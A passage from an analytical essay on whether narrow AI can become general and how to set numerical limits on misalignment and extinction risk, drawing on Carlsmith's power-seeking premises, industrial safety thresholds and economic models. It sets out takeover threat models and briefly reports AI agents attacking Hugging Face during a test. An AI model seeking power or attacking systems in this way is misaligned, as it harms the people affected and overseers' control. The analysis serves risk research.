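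Chollet points out that developers can improve a system's skill at a fixed task by giving it more practice, which is a reason to doubt that narrow development will produce a broadly capable system. The task's score doesn't reward anything that would help elsewhere, so a system can keep getting better at Go indefinitely without becoming any more general.

When Qwen practised poker, it reasoned in words, and it could apply the same habits, such as working through cases, to mathematics it already partly knew. A conventional poker program takes in cards and outputs bets, so it can't apply what it learns about probability to an algebra problem.

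This is strong evidence about systems with restricted inputs and outputs, but weaker evidence about a narrow system that works in an open-ended environment, such as a company's network, where it might come across text, people and other programs. The evidence also depends on somebody looking for unexpected abilities. Biologists had studied Evo 2 extensively before Breslow and colleagues thought to test whether it could learn rules from examples.

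### Joining specialists together

A collection of AI systems might be broadly capable even if each system stays narrow. Drexler's proposal for AI services relies on this possibility, while *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) treats it as a danger. The paper describes a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents that together can do what a general intelligence could, although none of them could do so alone. It compares this network to a company or a research institute, which can handle problems that no single employee could.

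They illustrate this with a financial report. One agent takes the request and assigns the work. A second searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts revenue and income figures from the filings, and a fourth runs code to analyse the trends. The first agent then writes the summary. For this to happen on a large scale, agents need common protocols for finding and instructing one another, and adding new agents has to be cheap. Specialists would remain in use as long as they cost less than a top general model and do the job well enough.

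The change could be gradual, or it could be sudden if somebody introduced a much better coordinating agent. It might also go unnoticed, because developers usually test one system at a time. Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring whether groups of agents routinely solve problems that no member can solve alone, and how varied those problems are. The network might also include people. If the agents set the goals and hired human experts only for small, specialised jobs, it would still be a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

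The mechanism is plausible, but the financial report is a poor example of narrow systems becoming general, because agents that can take instructions, search the news and summarise results presumably run on language models, which are already fairly general. Putting AlphaFold, a chess engine and a route planner behind a common menu would produce a system with three functions. Adding a hundred more specialists would give it 103, and it would still fail at a request outside them, such as writing a poem. To handle unexpected requests, the network would need a part that is already fairly general, able to interpret the request, break it into jobs the specialists can do, and detect when the result is wrong.

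Part of the argument is also out of date. Tomašev and colleagues pointed out that most models couldn't complete software tasks that take a person three hours or more. By May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. As single models improve, a patchwork of systems becomes less necessary for general ability, although cost would still be a reason to use one. Drexler's version addresses the problem of the missing poem because some of its services develop new ones. Its breadth would then depend on how well AI can develop those services.

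### AI systems that build AI systems

An AI system wouldn't need to be general to build a general one, because designing a network, choosing its training settings and fixing its code require a lot of knowledge about machine learning but none about unrelated subjects such as Roman history. Aguirre expects that once AI systems are as good at AI research as human researchers, the result will probably be runaway progress, and he thinks this has arguably begun.

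The companies' own figures show AI quickly taking on more of their research, with important qualifications. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic notes that it used its own models to rate it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from the same month, announced an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks of a few days, while people still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the intern's successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. In an independent test by Kirgis and colleagues in July, AI agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the scientists who had worked on those questions rejected both results.

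All of these systems are general language models, so the figures are about general AI producing more capable general AI. There is no comparable evidence here on whether a narrow research system could produce a general one. It might do so by training a network on a large collection of human text, in which case the breadth would again come from the text. This seems unlikely to happen by accident, because somebody would have to supply the text and a great deal of computing power. Aguirre observes that narrow AI was never the field's real goal and that many leading companies openly aim for AGI. A general successor is much more likely to be built deliberately than by accident.

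### Putting a number on it

The best-known forecasts estimate when AGI will arrive by any route. Aguirre cites odds from March 2025 of 25% that AGI, by some definition, would arrive within one to two years, and 50% within two to five. By July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus showed August 2028 for a "weakly general" system and October 2032 for a more demanding definition. Because companies are trying to build AGI, these forecasts provide almost no evidence about how likely it is to emerge from narrow work.

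A forecaster could estimate the chance of a broadly capable system emerging from narrow development by choosing a period and a test for broad ability, then judging each route separately. The estimate for each route would be the probability that somebody tries it multiplied by the probability that it works if tried. The first probability is close to one for all four routes, but estimates of the second are mostly missing.

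| Route | Does it work from a narrow start? |
|---|---|
| Predicting one kind of data | Yes for text, which covers almost every subject; only slightly for DNA |
| Transfer from one subject | Unknown, because the experiments began with general models |
| Joining specialists | Not shown without a general coordinator |
| Automated AI research | Not shown for a narrow system |

Suppose a forecaster guessed 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% for the four routes over the next ten years. These numbers are invented. If the routes were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

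1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 17%

The routes aren't independent, because combining specialist systems may require a service that builds new AI, and automated research may rely on text prediction. If the most likely route succeeded whenever any other did, the total probability would be only 10%.

The probability depends mostly on what "narrow" describes. If it describes the developer's aim, the probability is close to 100%, because broad systems already emerge from narrow development all the time. Most coding assistants, for example, run on general language models. If "narrow" describes the finished system, the probability for any one system is zero by definition, and only combinations of systems or their successors could be broad.

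It is uncertain how likely a system trained only on narrow data is to become general. If researchers examined 1,000 such systems and none had become general, they could be 95% confident that the chance for each system was below about 0.3%. But at 0.3% each, there would still be a 26% chance that at least one of the next 100 became general, and the estimate might not apply to those systems if they were larger than any in the sample. A better reason to expect a much lower figure is that data such as protein structures or chess positions contain almost nothing from which a system could learn about people, computers or money. This makes accidental generality very unlikely, but nobody has turned the argument into a probability that could be used in a safety limit.

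## How does a limit on catastrophe become a limit on misalignment?

Suppose a regulator announced that no AI system may have more than a 1% chance of being misaligned. Developers couldn't tell whether their systems met this rule, because it doesn't specify how severe the harm would be, what period or how many systems the 1% covers, whether the 1% assumes that anyone uses the system, or whose estimate counts.

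### What a percentage leaves out

Severity matters because misalignment includes trivial misbehaviour, and by that standard nearly every large language model is misaligned. A useful limit therefore has to specify a harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that an AI system must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a set amount of damage.

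The unit in which a limit is stated can change how much risk it allows by orders of magnitude. Koessler and colleagues note that aviation regulators count failures per flight-hour and nuclear regulators count deaths per plant-year. An AI limit could apply per year, per model, or once for all time. Under a per-model limit, a company that released ten models a year could run about ten times the risk of a company that released one.

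If the risk in each year is r and never changes, the risk over N years is

1 − (1 − r)^N

A risk of 0.1% a year becomes 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, over a century. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies the same formula to risk per century to show that long-run totals can be misleading. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting another billion years, the risk per century would have to be below about two in a million. Thorstad adds that people alive now can do little about risks in the distant future, which is a good reason to state a limit per year.

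Forecasters also have to state what their estimates assume. A forecast of catastrophe by some date includes the chance that nobody builds the dangerous system, but someone deciding whether to release a finished system needs the probability of catastrophe if it is released. Even release may be too late a starting point, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

Finally, nobody can observe these probabilities directly, so people have to estimate them. *A model based approach to AI existential risk*, which describes an interactive model for calculating the risk, notes that one expert may estimate a probability at 15% and another may estimate the same probability at 80%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. That is a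 sensible aim, but precise wording won't make evaluators agree on the probability of an event that has never happened.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to break the risk into parts is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, science or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to predict what they would gain from power over people, which he calls strategic awareness. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

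His argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070, and he gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column shows how the argument applies to a typical narrow system, such as AlphaFold or a chess engine.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | For a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | Fails: the system isn't an APS system |
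| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Holds, but the incentive is to build a tool |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | Fails: the system has no tendency to seek power |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Fails as stated, though an error could be as costly |
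| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Fails: the system doesn't try to gain or keep power |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Unaffected, but the system doesn't get this far |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Under a 7% limit, the same future would therefore have counted as acceptable in 2021 and unacceptable a year later. He never claimed much precision, and his result ranged from about 1% to 40% when he used low and high guesses for each premise.

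He also warns that people may not fully imagine the earlier premises being true when they judge a later one, and so may treat the premises as more independent than they are. Adding premises tends to lower the final estimate, because most people are reluctant to give any premise a probability near 100%. Catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true. As a partial check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, but he had tried to keep his numbers consistent, so this isn't independent confirmation.

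The risk estimate depends heavily on which premises are assumed to be true. If people can build APS systems and have strong reasons to, as the first two premises state, the risk is about 10%. If the trillion-dollar damage in premise 4 has already happened, the risk is 0.40 × 0.95, or 38%.

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, takes the opposite approach and asks what could save humanity. Research might stall, governments might ban it, powerful systems might have harmless goals, or people might catch and disable the dangerous ones. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working when the previous ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. It falls to one in 10,000 if each has a 90% chance, and rises to about 66% if each has a 10% chance. The 6.25% can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's 5%, because it covers a few thousand years instead of about fifty.

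### Why narrow systems drop out of the chain

Carlsmith says AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because, although it plans, it models only the board. He thinks self-driving cars probably lack it too. He agrees that systems without any drive for power can do a lot of harm, but argues that this harm is "more easily limited by the power they already have". Such systems also won't resist when people try to stop them, so people have a much better chance of noticing and fixing the problem in time.

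Carlsmith's categories don't exactly match the line between narrow and general systems. An APS system needs to excel at only some powerful tasks, such as hacking. A specialised cyber agent that understood its operators could qualify, although that understanding would make it broader than most narrow systems.

Other narrow systems also carry some risk. Participants in a workshop on the interactive model pointed out that a system with advanced abilities but little planning or awareness might take a single, highly dangerous action, such as designing and releasing a bioweapon. A protein model can't release a bioweapon, but a system that also ran a laboratory might.

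The workshop participants also found that premise 3 makes the later premises harder to judge. Even if alignment is hard, some aligned APS systems might exist and reduce the risk of a takeover. Several participants suggested splitting the premise into two parts, the likelihood of building misaligned APS systems and the difficulty of building aligned ones, to show more clearly how the difficulty of alignment affects deployment decisions. A limit on misalignment concerns the first part, the likelihood of misalignment, for a particular system.

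### Dividing the limit by the danger

Let m be the probability that a system is misaligned, and let c be the chance that a misaligned system of that kind causes an existential catastrophe in a year of use. The annual probability of catastrophe from its misalignment is then m × c. If T is the highest annual probability that people will tolerate, m × c must not exceed T, so

m ≤ T / c

T might be based on the safety rules of other industries, or on weighing the benefits of AI against the danger. An illustrative T of one in a million a year is about a thousand times lower than Carlsmith's original 5% spread evenly over the years to 2070.

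Two examples with invented values of c show how the tolerated probability of misalignment varies. A capable general agent that has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year if misaligned has a tolerated probability of 0.000001 / 0.1, or one in 100,000. For a narrow system with a c of one in 10,000, the tolerated probability is one in 100. The narrow system can be a thousand times more likely to be misaligned and still pose the same yearly risk of catastrophe. Whether a developer could show that a system meets the stricter limit is a separate problem.

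In a related criticism, Koessler and colleagues say that AI companies setting capability thresholds mostly ask whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and neglect how likely that harm is. This can make the thresholds too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may have good defences. Neglecting the likelihood of harm amounts to treating c as 1 in the formula.

When c is smaller than T, the formula sets no limit on misalignment. A chess engine could be certain to misbehave and still pose less than a one in a million risk of ending civilisation. But this applies only to existential catastrophe. Software that recommends drug doses might also have a tiny c for human extinction, but it could have a high chance of killing a patient when it goes wrong. It would need a second calculation, with T and c set for patient deaths, which would probably give a much stricter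 limit.

The formula also leaves out misuse. If T covers every way a system could lead to catastrophe, and misuse adds an annual risk of u, the limit becomes (T − u) / c. For a biological design tool, u could be larger than T. No amount of alignment would then make the tool acceptable, and the developer would have to restrict who can use it.

When experts disagree about c, a regulator should average their estimates of c rather than the limits those estimates imply, because the risk is proportional to c. Suppose one expert says that c is 0.1, another says 0.0001, and the regulator trusts them equally. The average estimate is 0.05, which gives a limit of about one in 50,000. The more worried expert has much more influence on this limit, even with equal weight. Averaging the two limits would instead give about one in 200, at which the expected risk would be 250 times T.

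### Many systems and many copies

One system could use up the whole of T, which leaves nothing for the others. With n systems that fail independently, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − (1 − mc)^n. When failures are rare, this is very close to n × m × c, so the limit for each system becomes

m ≤ T / (nc)

| Illustrative system | c | Limit for one system | Limit for each of 20 independent systems |
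|---|---|---|---|
| General agent | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Narrow system | 0.0001 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 |

If T is the risk that humanity as a whole will tolerate, n has to include every developer's systems. If five companies each allowed themselves a risk of T, their combined risk would be five times the tolerated level.

A million copies of one model count as one system here. They have the same weights, so if training gave one copy a bad goal, it gave the rest the same goal. The number of copies affects c, which must be the chance that all the copies together cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith suggests that copies of a misaligned system may coordinate and share information much better than groups of humans do, and the Hugging Face attack suggests that he is right to worry.

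Models from different companies are somewhere in between, since they often learn from similar text with similar methods. Two products built on the same open-weight model are even more alike. When it isn't clear how closely failures are linked, T / (nc) is the cautious choice, because the chance that at least one system causes a catastrophe is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. But that isn't cautious enough if several misaligned systems could together cause a catastrophe that none could cause alone. That risk would then need its own share of T.

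### If a narrow system becomes broad

The narrow system's allowance of one in 100 depends on its staying narrow. Let q be the chance that it becomes broad, given that it is misaligned, and suppose that it would then be as dangerous as the general agent. Its real value of c is

c = (1 − q) × 0.0001 + q × 0.1

If q is one in 1,000, c doubles and the limit tightens from one in 100 to about one in 200. If q is 1%, the limit is about one in 1,100, and if q is 10%, it is about one in 10,000. The limit falls by about 90% even when the system is 99% likely to stay narrow, because the broad version is a thousand times more dangerous.

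The limit on misalignment must therefore be stricter when evidence about q is weak. A survey of 1,000 narrow systems in which none became general would still be consistent with a q of about 0.3%, and the limit at that value is roughly one in 400. A developer who wanted the full one in 100 would need a reason to think that q was far below one in 1,000. AlphaFold's narrow data is a good reason to think so. The case is much weaker for a cyber tool that reads whatever it finds on a network.

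Rules written for narrow systems can also end up applied to broad ones. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models and mainly address narrow AI. An error rate that was reasonable for an image classifier could be far too high for a language model doing the same job.

Many products sold for one purpose don't qualify for the narrow allowance. A billing assistant built on a general language model doesn't, for example, because q is effectively 1 if its filter fails. Its developer should start from the general model's c and lower it only as far as they can trust the filter and the limits on the assistant's access to hold.

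## What probabilities of disaster do other fields accept?

The formula for limiting misalignment requires a value for T, the yearly probability of catastrophe that people will tolerate. Regulators of reactors, aircraft, rockets and factories have chosen such numbers for decades, and writers on AI often borrow them.

### The official numbers

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has guidelines for reactor core damage and for large early releases, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can get away. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *System Design and Analysis* (2024), covers aircraft failures that would kill two or more people. The limits for rocket launches are in *Safety criteria*, a section of the online federal regulations (eCFR). In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates dangers from work and gives its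 limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

| Event | Limit | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to a reactor core | 1 in 10,000 | Per reactor per year | NRC |
| Large early release from a reactor | 1 in 100,000 | Per reactor per year | NRC |
| Catastrophic aircraft failure | About 1 in a billion | Per flight hour, for each kind of failure | FAA |
| Death or serious injury of one member of the public in a launch | 1 in a million | Per launch | eCFR |
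| Deaths and serious injuries among the whole public in a launch | 0.0001 expected | Per launch | eCFR |
| Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 | Per year | HSE |
| Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Per year | HSE |
| An accident that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | Per industrial site per year | HSE |

The aircraft limit looks by far the strictest mostly because it is set per flight hour and for each kind of failure. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aircraft systems were causing about four accidents per 10 million flight hours, and regulators wanted fewer than one. They assumed that a large aircraft has 100 kinds of failure that could cause a fatal accident, so they allowed each kind a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion per hour. For an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year, the limits for all 100 kinds add up to about a 1 in 3,300 chance of a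 fatal accident each year.

The nuclear figures are guidelines for judging changes to a plant. If a change would add less than 1 in a million a year to the chance of core damage, the NRC will consider it without asking for the plant's total chance. If it would add between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, the owner has to show that the total is below 1 in 10,000 a year. The NRC would not normally consider a bigger increase, but it calls all these boundaries indicative. They apply to each reactor separately. The world has about 440 reactors, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage a year, a core would be damaged somewhere about once every 23 years.

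The American nuclear rules have never been entirely settled. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) once proposed limiting the probability of a large radioactive release to one in a million per year. Its staff found the limit unworkable because it would have been stricter than the safety goals it was meant to support (NRC, 1998). Under new licensing rules called Part 53, companies that want to build reactors propose their own risk measures and targets, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

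### What "tolerable" means

HSE sorts risks into three regions. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major chemical hazards, traces this approach to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. For a member of the public, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases. A risk below about 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable, meaning that people treat risks of that size as trivial in daily life. Gas accidents in Britain in the late 1990s were in this region, killing about 1 in every 1.5 million people a year.

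Risks between these two levels are tolerable only if whoever creates them assesses them properly, reviews them from time to time, and keeps them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In practice, a company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent.

Suppose 1,000 people live near a factory and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of dying in an accident there. New valves would halve that risk for 20 years, preventing one death on average. In 2001, HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million. If the valves cost £1 million, the factory clearly has to install them, and it might well have to at £2 million, because the rule is designed to favour safety. At £100 million, it could probably refuse.

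Most British industries keep risks far below the upper limits. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died in accidents at work, against a limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE says that its upper limits "rarely bite" and that it derived them from the activities that are hardest to control. Anyone who cites 1 in 10,000 as the risk that Britain accepts is therefore citing the highest risk that HSE would normally tolerate. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues report that industry widely uses HSE's 2001 booklet, and they criticise the results.

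The United States may be moving away from this kind of rule for radiation. In July 2026 the NRC proposed deleting the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" from its radiation rules while keeping the exposure limits, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). Companies would still have to stay within those limits, but the rules would no longer use that phrase to require them to reduce exposure further.

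### One person's risk and many deaths at once

A limit on individual risk stays the same whether a factory has ten neighbours or ten thousand, so regulators also have rules for accidents that kill many people at once. The launch rules include both kinds of limit. If 1,000 people each had a one in a million chance of injury or death, each would be within the individual limit, but the expected number of casualties would be 0.001. That is ten times the collective limit, so the launch would not be allowed.

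HSE's rule about 50 deaths belongs to the second family. It came from a study of Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial sites on the Thames, and is partly a political judgement about that one place. Analysts plotted how often accidents there might kill at least a given number of people, and compared the result with natural disasters. Parliament discussed the findings, and after improvements at the sites, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

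The launch rules also address how much harm a failure would cause. An operator can comply by showing that no reasonably foreseeable failure, if it occurred, would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties in areas the operator doesn't control. This resembles a limit on c, the chance that a misaligned system causes a catastrophe. An operator can't meet this test by arguing that the rocket is unlikely to fail, but can instead comply by demonstrating high reliability or using a system that aborts the flight.

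### Extending the limits to extinction

If an event kills everyone, each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance that it happens, so the limits on individual risk also apply to extinction risk. Under those limits, an extinction risk above 1 in 10,000 a year would be unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million a year would be broadly acceptable.

Extending the other family takes an assumption about how much rarer a bigger accident has to be. If F is the highest tolerable yearly probability of an accident that kills N people, HSE's criterion becomes

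F = (1/5,000) × (50/N)^a

where a says how quickly the limit tightens. If a is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times less likely. For eight billion deaths, that gives 1.25 in a trillion, or roughly one in a trillion a year. HSE has never published such a figure, and the extrapolation here is plain arithmetic. It comes out 80 million times stricter than the individual limit.

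There is a stronger case for applying the individual limit to AI. HSE bases such limits on everyone's right to a certain level of protection. If an oil refinery may not expose its neighbours to more than a 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year, it is hard to see why an AI company could expose them, and everybody else, to more. But the limit is only a maximum. An extinction risk of exactly 1 in 10,000 a year would mean 800,000 expected deaths a year and about a 1% chance of extinction within a century. Survivors of a refinery fire can also compensate the victims' families and change the rules, whereas extinction would leave nobody to do so. The individual limit doesn't account for that difference, or for people who haven't been born yet.

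The one-in-a-trillion figure is much less reliable. HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The figure also depends heavily on the exponent a. Dutch guidelines for dangerous plants have used an exponent of 2, because people mind one accident with 100 deaths more than 100 accidents with one death each. With that exponent, HSE's criterion would give less than one in a hundred billion billion.

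Even the milder figure may be too strict to be useful. Ord estimates that asteroids and comets have about a one in a million chance per century of destroying humanity's future. To meet the milder figure, AI would have to be about 8,000 times less dangerous than that. People spend money watching for asteroids, but hardly anyone thinks the remaining danger is intolerable. The comparison is limited, though, because asteroid risk, unlike AI risk, isn't something people choose to create.

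HSE's booklet also suggests a third answer, which is to set no number. It says society regards some consequences as too extreme to accept "however small the likelihood". HSE wants stricter precautions when the evidence is uncertain and the harm could be irreversible or affect future generations. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) adds in its guide to the nuclear limits that other industries don't necessarily get the same limits, because people find some hazards more acceptable than others.

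The rules of other industries therefore give good reason to reject an extinction risk above 1 in 10,000 a year and to want a much lower one, but they don't show how much lower. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% by 2070 averages about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is ten times even the 1 in 10,000 limit.

### The Trinity test

Scientists have occasionally had to consider the risk of extinction. In 1942, while planning the atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If that released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think it couldn't, and the Trinity test went ahead in July 1945. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller found that the heated air would always lose energy to radiation faster than the reactions could supply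 it. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support.

The famous number dates from 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, who had led the Chicago part of the project. According to Buck, Compton had decided not to go ahead if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculations came out slightly lower. Bethe rejected this story in the 1970s, saying that the physicists had found ignition to be impossible, so there was never a probability to compare with a limit. In his 1956 memoir, Compton gave no such figure and wrote only that the bombs must never be made without a firm conclusion that they couldn't explode the air or the sea.

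Three in a million is therefore weak evidence of what the scientists would have accepted. If they did set that limit, it was for one test during a world war, and the people who would have died had no say in it. It corresponded to about 7,000 expected deaths in the world population of the time.

### Particle colliders

In 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, some people worried that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Two groups of physicists reviewed the danger, and both pointed out that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or stars. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz calculated that the chance of catastrophe was below two in 100 million. The other group, led by Wit Busza, argued mainly from theory that dangerous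 strangelets don't exist.

The physicist Adrian Kent argued in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004) that a bound of two in 100 million was less reassuring than it sounded. With six billion people alive, it still allowed an expected loss of up to 120 lives, and Busza's most cautious bound allowed up to 60,000. Kent argued that consistency with the rules on radiation would require a risk of no more than about one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) a year, even without counting future generations. That is over a thousand times stricter than the figure extrapolated from HSE.

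Kent's criticism is right about the bound, but a bound is different from an estimate. Dar and his colleagues had shown how large the risk could be at most, given their assumptions, and it could easily have been zero. CERN's 2008 review of its Large Hadron Collider reported that cosmic rays had already caused as many collisions on Earth as about 100,000 of the collider's whole research programmes would. This argument has a gap, because particles made by cosmic rays usually fly on through the planet, while some made in a collider would move slowly enough to stay. The reviewers therefore also looked at very dense stars, which would have stopped the fast particles and have survived anyway.

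In both episodes, the physicists mostly tried to show that disaster was impossible, and didn't argue that a small chance of it was worth taking. AI developers can't yet make a similar case. They don't have billions of years of natural evidence about advanced AI systems to examine, and no known law of physics prevents a capable system from having bad goals.

### What AI writers have taken from these cases

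When the Future of Life Institute released its AI Safety Index in December 2025, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell called for AI companies to prove that they could reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in 100 million, a level he described as in line with nuclear reactor requirements. The NRC's guideline for a large early release is 1,000 times looser, although designers of a few newer reactors have calculated core-damage figures close to Russell's. His number is easier to defend on the grounds that losing control of AI would be far worse than a reactor accident. If losing control killed everyone, a yearly risk of one in 100 million would still mean about 80 expected deaths a year.

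Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, drew on the Trinity nuclear test instead. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), he, Joshua Engels, David Baek and Subhash Kantamneni studied how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. Tegmark wants companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a race to AGI ends with humanity losing control of the Earth. His own estimate is above 90%. The constant is useful to ask for, but it measures the risk without setting an acceptable level. Its name is also unfortunate, since Compton may never have calculated such a probability. Tegmark has to extrapolate from games between language models, whereas the Trinity physicists worked from known nuclear reactions.

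The choice of T greatly changes what a developer would have to show. The table uses the values of c invented earlier, 0.1 for a capable general agent and 0.0001 for a narrow system. Losing control counts as an existential catastrophe.

| Where T comes from | T, per year | Highest chance of misalignment, general agent | Highest chance of misalignment, narrow system |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE's ceiling for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | No limit |
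| HSE's broadly acceptable level | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Russell's proposal | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| HSE's 50-death rule, extended | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 80 billion | 1 in 80 million |

### Does it make sense to borrow these numbers?

An engineer might object that none of these limits apply to AI. Aviation regulators have accident records covering many millions of flight hours, and manufacturers can test a valve until it breaks. The worst aircraft accident kills the people on board and perhaps some on the ground. An AI catastrophe has never happened, and the harm it could do has no obvious upper bound, so a borrowed limit might only encourage companies to invent a probability that meets it.

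Part of the answer is that a limit expresses how much risk people will tolerate, which they can decide before anyone knows how to measure it. The lack of an upper bound is a reason for a lower limit. The contrast in data is also smaller than it looks, because no one has watched a single aircraft design long enough to observe a one in a billion failure. Engineers calculate such figures from the failure rates of parts. The reactor figures come from models too, and the NRC acknowledges that these models can't explicitly assess some influences, such as how well the plant's operator performs as an organisation. But engineers do have failure rates for pumps and valves, and nobody has anything comparable for the goals of a neural network. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to claims that a system meets a limit than to having one.

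Copying only the number would also leave out much of what makes aircraft and reactors safe. The FAA doesn't accept a calculated probability of one in a billion on its own if experience indicates that the failure can occur, and it requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. The NRC expects defence in depth, or several independent barriers between a fault and the public. A comparable rule for AI might require that a misaligned system could cause a catastrophe only if at least one independent safeguard also failed. A second copy of the same model wouldn't count as independent. Developers could test whether a system meets parts of this rule without knowing how likely misalignment is.

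## How much extinction risk could the benefits of AI justify?

Risk limits borrowed from reactors and aircraft don't account for how much good AI might do. Other power stations could replace a reactor, but it is hard to name a substitute for a technology that might cure most diseases and make everyone many times richer. Some economists and philosophers have therefore estimated the probability of extinction at which people would be no better off with advanced AI than without it. Their answers range from about 0.001% to 97%, and a few assumptions account for most of the difference.

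### Forty years of growth, or none

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors then stay at the new level of consumption for good. If people use the AI for t years,

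consumption = C₀ × e^(gt)

chance of survival = e^(−δt)

where C₀ is consumption today, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk.

To compare extra consumption with a risk of death, Jones needs a price for life. A typical American figure for a year of life is $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year. A year of life is therefore worth about six years of consumption, a ratio that Jones calls v. Another year of AI is worth having as long as

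δ × v < g

The left side is the expected loss of life, and the right side is the gain in consumption. At the start, the loss is 1% × 6 = 6%, less than the 10% gain, so people should begin. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises. They should stop when v reaches 10.

How fast v rises depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At a value of 1, which economists call log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. v then reaches 10 only when consumption has multiplied by e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10% a year. The chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the best choice in this model is to accept a one in three chance of human extinction.

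If the yearly risk is 2%, the loss at the start is 12%, which is more than 10%, so people should never switch the AI on. Jones says he made up both risks. Nobody can tell a 1% yearly risk from a 2% one, yet the difference changes the answer from 40 years of use to none.

Higher risk aversion also lowers the total risk people should accept. When risk aversion is 2, each doubling of consumption adds only half as much well-being as the one before. With the yearly risk back at 1%, people should then stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%. When risk aversion is 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%.

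Jones adds that poor people have more reason to accept the risk than rich people do. Under log utility, someone with a fifth of the average American's consumption has a v of about 4.4 and would accept the 2% yearly risk that the average American should refuse.

### Why longer lives count for so much

In Jones's second model, people face the danger only once, when they adopt the AI. If they survive, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. Jones also tries an extreme case in which consumption becomes infinite immediately, and a case in which AI cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, so people live 200 years on average instead of 100. The table shows the highest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting.

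| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
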